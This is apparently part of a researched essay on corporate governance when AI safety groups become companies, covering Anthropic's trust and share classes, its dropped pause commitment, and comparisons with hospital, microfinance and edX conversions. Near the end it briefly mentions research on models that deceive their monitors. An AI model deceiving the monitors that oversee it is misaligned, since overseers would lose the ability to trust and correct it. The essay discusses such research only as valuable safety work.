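Anthropic began in 2021 as a company, so it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, and its founders designed its safeguards themselves. The best known is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove some of its directors. The trust was originally to elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

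The trust now elects four of seven directors. One of the four seats needs a further approval, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, so the trust may have a completely free choice for only three. Anthropic divided the other powers among several classes of shares when it listed in November 2026:

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
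| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Election and removal of the trust's four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A vote on a few matters only | No |

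The public can't outvote the founders, however many shares Anthropic issues. This prevents a hostile takeover and protects managers from shareholders who want quicker profits. It also prevents shareholders from forcing the company to be more cautious. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic and have no general vote. But Google, like several other suppliers of chips and computing, has contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner points out that this doesn't show that any supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure the company.

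If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favored a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes would too. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in its holding company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

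Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for the listing, describes the trust as a means "to help ensure" that the company balances its goals responsibly. The filing states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it and replace directors who ignored them. They also receive advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

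### Who can change the trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. This keeps shareholders out of the choice, but it also means nobody outside the trust can easily replace trustees who become passive.

Shareholders can change the trust itself. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority could do so without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic described the trust as an experiment, so it had some reason to let shareholders override it. But outsiders could not tell how hard an override would be. Just before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported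 that the trust's terms were still undisclosed. loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust in the company's September 2026 charter, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees are therefore a check on the founders, but perhaps a weak one, because many own a lot of Anthropic stock. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board.

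### The trust's record

The trust's public record consists mostly of appointments. Its directors first became a majority in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The majority ended about a month later, when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. The trust had the right to a majority but had still not filled his seat on October 7, more than four months later. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

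Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But the rule against financial stakes protects the trust less well if trustees can later take well-paid jobs at the company.

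When Anthropic filed, the four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. None of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The trustees can take expert advice, but they may depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

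### The dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safeguards fall behind. According to the essay, a longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

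In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. They were in a company policy, which is much easier to change than a charter. The trust's directors were not yet a majority of the board, so they could not have stopped the change without support from others.

The dispute grew in the week of Anthropic's listing. On November 18, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company," according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision. The signers included safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, among them the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers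 counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company but won't slow down on its own, because it thinks a slowdown has to include the whole industry. In the filing, Anthropic also describes AI that speeds up AI research as central to its business, and warns that without such AI it will lose to its rivals.

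Anthropic argues reasonably that a pause by one developer might achieve little if the others carried on. But every developer can make that argument, and a promise to pause only if competitors do gives no protection during a race. Anthropic's investors also benefit from the conclusion, so it should be examined closely. The trust and the founders' share determine who decides whether to pause, but neither obliges anyone to do so.

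### A contract, then a purchase

Suppose a small PBC has 12 researchers who test AI models for deception. It has $1.8 million left and spends $300,000 a month, enough for six months. A bank offers it $200,000 a month for two years to test the security of the bank's chatbots, which would occupy six of the researchers. With the contract, the company would lose $100,000 a month, and its money would last 18 months.

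The company turns down the contract. Three months later, a leading AI developer offers to buy the company for $40 million and wants all 12 researchers to work on the developer's models.

Managers usually decide on contracts, although many boards vote on large ones. Selling a Delaware company normally requires approval from its board and from holders of a majority of the votes.

| Device | Power over the contract | Power over the purchase |
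|---|---|---|
| One mission director on a board of three | Can object, but the other two can outvote him | Can object, but the other two can outvote him |
| Founders' shares with seven votes each | Can block it through the directors the founders elect | Can block it |
| Guardian seat that nobody has filled | None | None |
| Transfer of control at a $500 million valuation | None, because the company is worth too little | None, because the price is too low |
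| Charity's special share with a veto over a sale | None, unless the charter covers large contracts | Can block it |
| Trust that elects most of the directors | Can block it through its directors, if the board votes on the contract | Can block it through its directors |

The charity would find the bank's contract harder to stop than the purchase, although the contract would take half of the researchers away from their work. Most vetoes apply to events that lawyers can define, such as a sale or a charter change, but a contract that shifts the company's focus is ordinary business. The charity could ask for a clause requiring its consent before more than a third of the researchers move to work outside the mission, but it would then need regular reports on what everyone was doing.

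The founders are the only holders in the table who could block both steps on their own, but they might want to accept both. After months of worrying about salaries, they might welcome a $40 million sale that would make them rich.

The AI developer could also get much of what it wants without buying the company, by hiring eight of the researchers and paying $3 million for a licence to the software. A veto over a sale wouldn't cover the licence unless the charter extended the veto to licensing, and no board seat, trust or share class can force researchers to stay.

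### Why a veto doesn't pay salaries

If the charity blocks the purchase, the company still spends $300,000 a month, and after three months without the bank's contract it has $900,000 left. Halving its spending would let it last six more months instead of three, but it would probably have to dismiss about six researchers. The contract would have taken the same number away from safety research, but they would still have been at the company when the contract ended.

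New investors would probably need more than three months to complete a funding round, and they would know that the charity had just refused a $40 million offer. They might pay less or ask the charity to give up its veto first. Grants could also come too late, since a large funder such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund may take five months to decide.

The veto gives the charity bargaining power. In return for the charity's consent, the buyer might agree to keep publishing the test results or to let four researchers continue their work at a nonprofit. But the buyer will concede little if it thinks the charity would rather accept the sale than see the company close. The charity's threat to block the sale is more believable if the charity has money. With $1 million in reserve, it could lend the company enough to run at full strength for more than three extra months, which might be long enough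 to find another investor or a better buyer.

Anthropic's trust has a similar problem on a much larger scale. The company estimates it will net about $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying private share sale. But it has made about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner. If the trust's directors held back a new model for a year, Anthropic would still have to pay those bills, with less revenue.

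## What happened when charities in other fields became companies

Too few AI safety groups have become companies for anyone to estimate the effects statistically. Hundreds of American hospitals have changed from nonprofit to for-profit, so the effects there are much easier to study. Microfinance and online education each have one well-documented case in which a charity ended up with hundreds of millions of dollars.

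### Hospitals that became for-profit

Nonprofit hospitals mostly become companies after long periods of poor results, often as a last resort before closing. Simple before-and-after comparisons are therefore misleading. Care that gets worse after the conversion may have been declining anyway, and any improvement in finances may be due to better managers or fresh money.

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha tried to get around this problem in a 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA. They matched 237 converting hospitals with others of similar size and teaching status in the same area, and compared how the two groups changed, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* Profit margins grew by an average of 2.2% at the converting hospitals and 0.4% at the others. Mortality and the quality of care did not change meaningfully. Neither did the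 number of patients or the proportion who were poor, disabled or from a minority.

Even after matching, the converting hospitals started with lower margins than the comparison hospitals, so they had more room to recover. The study also relied on data from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, and had no reliable measure of charity care, so its results would not have shown whether a hospital treated fewer uninsured 30-year-olds after converting.

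*Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) used a different method and got a less favorable result. It followed 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019. All began as nonprofit or government hospitals, and 509 became for-profit. During those years, many states made conversions harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. Such a law affects whether a hospital converts but has little to do with how well that hospital is doing, so the paper used changes in state law to separate the effect of being for-profit from the effect of being in trouble.

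They found that hospitals that became for-profit spent less on emergency rooms, gave less care to patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and were less likely to offer social work services. The hospitals added intensive care beds for surgical patients, who are profitable, and cut other intensive care beds. Emergency visits rose at nearby nonprofit hospitals, probably because patients went there instead. Local death rates did not change in areas with a single hospital, the only areas tested. Patient satisfaction fell, but that finding comes from a simpler comparison that does not use the state laws.

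The hospitals' overall profitability did not rise significantly, because they lost donations and grants and had to pay more tax. Herpfer told the Darden School of Business, where he teaches, that "the whole thing looks like a wash." The public gets fewer community services from a for-profit hospital but also gives it less support.

The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. In the 2024 draft, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between hospitals) in the likelihood of being for-profit reduces emergency spending by $55,000 per bed, which is more than the average of about $40,000. Herpfer and colleagues think the estimate is so large because it mainly reflects hospitals in serious financial trouble.

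The two studies' findings on profits conflict, but their findings on poor patients may be compatible, because Joynt's team looked at poor people within Medicare, while Herpfer's counted days of hospital care for people on Medicaid.

Studies of similar hospital takeovers reach different conclusions about whether deaths increase. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 258 privatizations of government hospitals led to about 920 additional deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million a year. *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (Gao, Kim and Sevilir, 2025) found no increase in mortality after private equity firms bought hospitals. At former nonprofits, the new owners cut administrative staff by 33% over the long term, according to the German science news service idw. Another 2025 study, publicized by Harvard Medical School, found higher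 mortality after private equity purchases and suggested staff cuts as the likely cause.

Safety charities can convert from a stronger position than hospitals. Investors offered Apollo Research more money than it accepted, whereas a converting hospital may have no other way to stay open. A simple comparison of hospitals could therefore make conversion look worse than it is, while one of AI safety groups could make it look better, because it would compare promising groups that attracted investors with weaker ones that could not.

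The cuts in unprofitable services are more likely to carry over to AI safety, because investors have the same reason to dislike unprofitable work in either field. But the law also plays a part in the hospital cuts. To keep their tax exemption, nonprofit hospitals must meet specific conditions, such as running an emergency room open to everyone and treating patients on Medicaid, and these services were among those that shrank after conversion. Safety charities face no such list of conditions. They can already drop a research program without risking their exemption, provided their new work is also charitable, so conversion frees them from fewer duties.

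### Compartamos, a charity that became a bank

Microfinance institutions lend small sums to poor people whom ordinary banks don't serve. One of them, Compartamos, began in 1990 as a Mexican charity funded by grants. In 2000 the charity and other investors set up a for-profit finance company, which could raise commercial money and grow faster. According to CGAP (2007), a microfinance organization that had also funded Compartamos, the US aid agency USAID gave $2 million to ACCION, an international nonprofit that supports microfinance, and ACCION passed on $800,000 to help the charity buy its shares in the company.

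By the end of 2006, the company had 616,000 borrowers. In April 2007 its owners sold 30% of the shares on the stock market. Investors wanted 13 times as many shares as were on offer, and the price rose 22% on the first day. The sale valued the company at $1.53 billion, according to Baron (2008), in *Social Entrepreneurship Banco Compartamos*. The original investors had paid about $6 million. *What Would Leland Stanford Do* (2007), a paper on the sale, lists the owners just before it:

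| Owner | Stake | Value at $1.53 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Compartamos charity | 39.2% | $600 million |
| Directors and managers | 23.7% | $363 million |
| ACCION's investment fund | 18.1% | $277 million |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank | 10.6% | $162 million |
| Other private Mexican investors | 8.5% | $130 million |

Compartamos received no new money because the owners sold only existing shares, according to MFTransparency's *What Do IPOs Bring to Microfinance*. Executives received $150 million of the roughly $450 million in proceeds. Avalos, an early investor and board member, had borrowed $250,000 to buy shares in 2000. By the time of the sale they were worth $100 million, according to NextBillion's *Compartamos*. He sold a quarter of them and used the money to fund nonprofits.

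Much of this wealth came from poor borrowers, who could pay more than 100% interest a year. Muhammad Yunus, who founded the pioneering microfinance lender Grameen Bank, said the sale shocked him. CGAP asked whether private investors had wrongly profited from aid money, and whether the new shareholders would make it harder for the company to balance profit against borrowers' interests. In the company's favor, it soon had 765,000 clients, far more than nonprofit lenders in Latin America.

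Compartamos charged high interest rates before the sale, so the new shareholders can't explain them. At that time, ACCION, the International Finance Corporation and the charity together owned 68% of the company. These owners had a social purpose, yet they accepted rates that many people in their own field considered exploitative. A charity that keeps control of its AI safety company could also come to tolerate whatever makes the company grow.

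Researchers often look for mission drift in microfinance by tracking the average loan size, because poorer people tend to borrow less. In 2007, Compartamos had $316 million on loan, or about $413 per client, which doesn't suggest that it had abandoned small borrowers. But this measure may miss real drift, because a lender can keep making tiny loans and charge too much for them. It may also suggest drift that hasn't happened, because the average can rise when a loyal client's market stall grows and she needs a larger loan.

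CGAP's question about aid money also applies to AI safety, since donors paid for the early work at Ought, Apollo and Luthien. If one of the resulting companies became worth $1.5 billion, its founders would face similar complaints. The Compartamos charity could at least reply that it owned the largest stake, but Ought has not published the size of its stake in Elicit.

### The sale of edX

Harvard and MIT launched edX in 2012 as a nonprofit platform for online university courses. In 2021 they agreed to sell its assets for $800 million to 2U, a listed education company. 2U was to run edX as a public benefit company, with protections for learners and for the universities and teachers who supplied courses (MIT News, *MIT and Harvard agree to transfer edX to ed-tech firm 2U*). The two universities gave up direct control of the platform (Young, 2021, *2U Buys edX for $800M, In Surprise End to Nonprofit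 MOOC Provider*), but the nonprofit kept the underlying software, Open edX (Class Central, *Axim Collaborative*).

Harvard and MIT did not get back the $80 million they had contributed to edX over the years. The sale proceeds were to repay a recent $30 million credit line from the two universities, and the rest was to go to a nonprofit they would govern together, according to MIT News (2021). Many people in higher education argued that the sale undermined edX's mission of widening access to learning. Inside Higher Ed (2023) reported that some universities that had paid dues to edX were also concerned about getting no share of the money.

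Neither 2U nor edX was profitable at the time. The loan 2U took out to buy edX added $42 million a year to its interest costs, and 2U filed for bankruptcy in July 2024. Class Central's *Harvard and MIT’s $800 Million Mistake* (2024) blames the bankruptcy mainly on 2U's debt, particularly that loan.

The nonprofit, now called Axim Collaborative, kept its money because 2U paid in cash. If it had accepted 2U shares instead, it might have lost nearly all of it. Ought, by contrast, accepted shares in Elicit.

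Axim was slow to use its money. In the 2023 tax year it held $735 million and spent $9 million, less than the $15 million it earned from investments, according to EdSurge's *How Is Axim Collaborative Spending $800 Million From the Sale of EdX?* (2024). By February 2024 it had begun to fund other organizations' projects, which Times Higher Education's *After pioneering edX, Harvard and MIT tackle online access afresh* (2024) described as a more conventional way to help students. We can't judge from one year's accounts what Axim will eventually achieve, but the public got little from the sale for at least two years.

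A safety charity that sells its main product could end up in Axim's position, with money and nobody left to run a program, though few will find an outside buyer with $800 million and most will have a much harder time agreeing on a fair price. The resulting delay might also do more harm in AI safety, where researchers such as Paul Christiano think a catastrophe could happen within a few years.

### How often nonprofit businesses make money

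Charities can also start a business without selling anything to investors, but many of these businesses lose money. Foster and Bradach (2005), in *Should nonprofits seek profits?*, randomly sampled US nonprofits that had received donations for a business venture in 2000 or 2001 and interviewed executives at 41 of them, excluding health care and education. Of these ventures, 71% were unprofitable, 24% were profitable and 5% broke even. Half of the profitable ones had not fully counted indirect costs such as managers' time, so perhaps only five of the 41 clearly made money.

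One youth charity sold salad dressing for $3.50 a bottle and thought each bottle cost $3.15 to make. It had left out unused ingredients and the hours when its workers had nothing to do, and including them raised the cost to $10.33. With the kitchen manager's salary, rent and a share of the charity's overhead, each bottle cost about $90. A safety charity could make a similar mistake by ignoring the hours its researchers spend helping the product team.

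Donors can keep a charity's business going even when it loses money. Foster and Bradach describe a job-training charity whose café, catering service and food business lost more than $250,000 a year and placed only ten students a year in jobs. The charity kept the businesses open because they impressed its donors.

*Social Sector Business Ventures* (Cohen, Kohl and Van, 2008) describes two other surveys from the same period, which found that between half and two-thirds of nonprofit ventures were profitable or breaking even. But one survey recruited volunteers through advertisements, the other started from experts' suggestions and personal contacts, and both methods favor successful ventures. Even in the second survey, only four of 72 organizations earned more than $50,000 a year in profit. Ordinary small businesses also struggle. Foster and Bradach cite figures showing that only 39% of them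 were profitable.

Profits from a charity's business don't necessarily reach its main work. Rebecca Tekula studied the tax forms of 700 social service organizations in New York from 2000 to 2005. As income from unrelated businesses rose, a smaller share of each donated dollar went to services, and the organizations put their profits back into the businesses, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. A separate study of large nonprofits found none that supported itself with a business distinct from its core work, NonProfit PRO reports.

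However, researchers who read 14 years of grant applications to a Canadian funder found that nonprofits learned to tie their commercial work more closely to their social goals, according to Worth's *How Non Profits Can Use Business as a Force for Good*. But applicants for such grants have a reason to describe their businesses as good for the mission, whether or not they are.

Most of these figures are about 20 years old and come from businesses with thin margins, such as cafés and shops. Software costs little to copy, so a safety product with customers could earn far more. Still, the figures suggest that a small sideline may not pay for a charity's research.

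### What drift would look like in safety research

When a hospital shrinks its emergency room, researchers can count the patients who go elsewhere. They have no similar way to measure the harm if a safety company stops studying how models deceive their monitors, because the result might be a danger that no one discovers. Other groups will take over the work only if somebody pays them.

The available counts are poor measures of how a company's research changes, because it could publish as many papers as before while moving from difficult questions to ones that interest its customers. A change of subject can also have scientific reasons, as it probably did at Conjecture. Researchers still disagree about whether for-profit takeovers of hospitals increase patient deaths, even with thousands of hospitals to study and reliable records of deaths.

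A safety group could make drift from its mission easier to see by publishing how its staff divide their time, starting at least a year before it converts. If research that no customer was paying for took 60% of staff time before it converted and 20% three years later, donors and employees could ask why. They would still have to judge whether the new work was worth more than the old.
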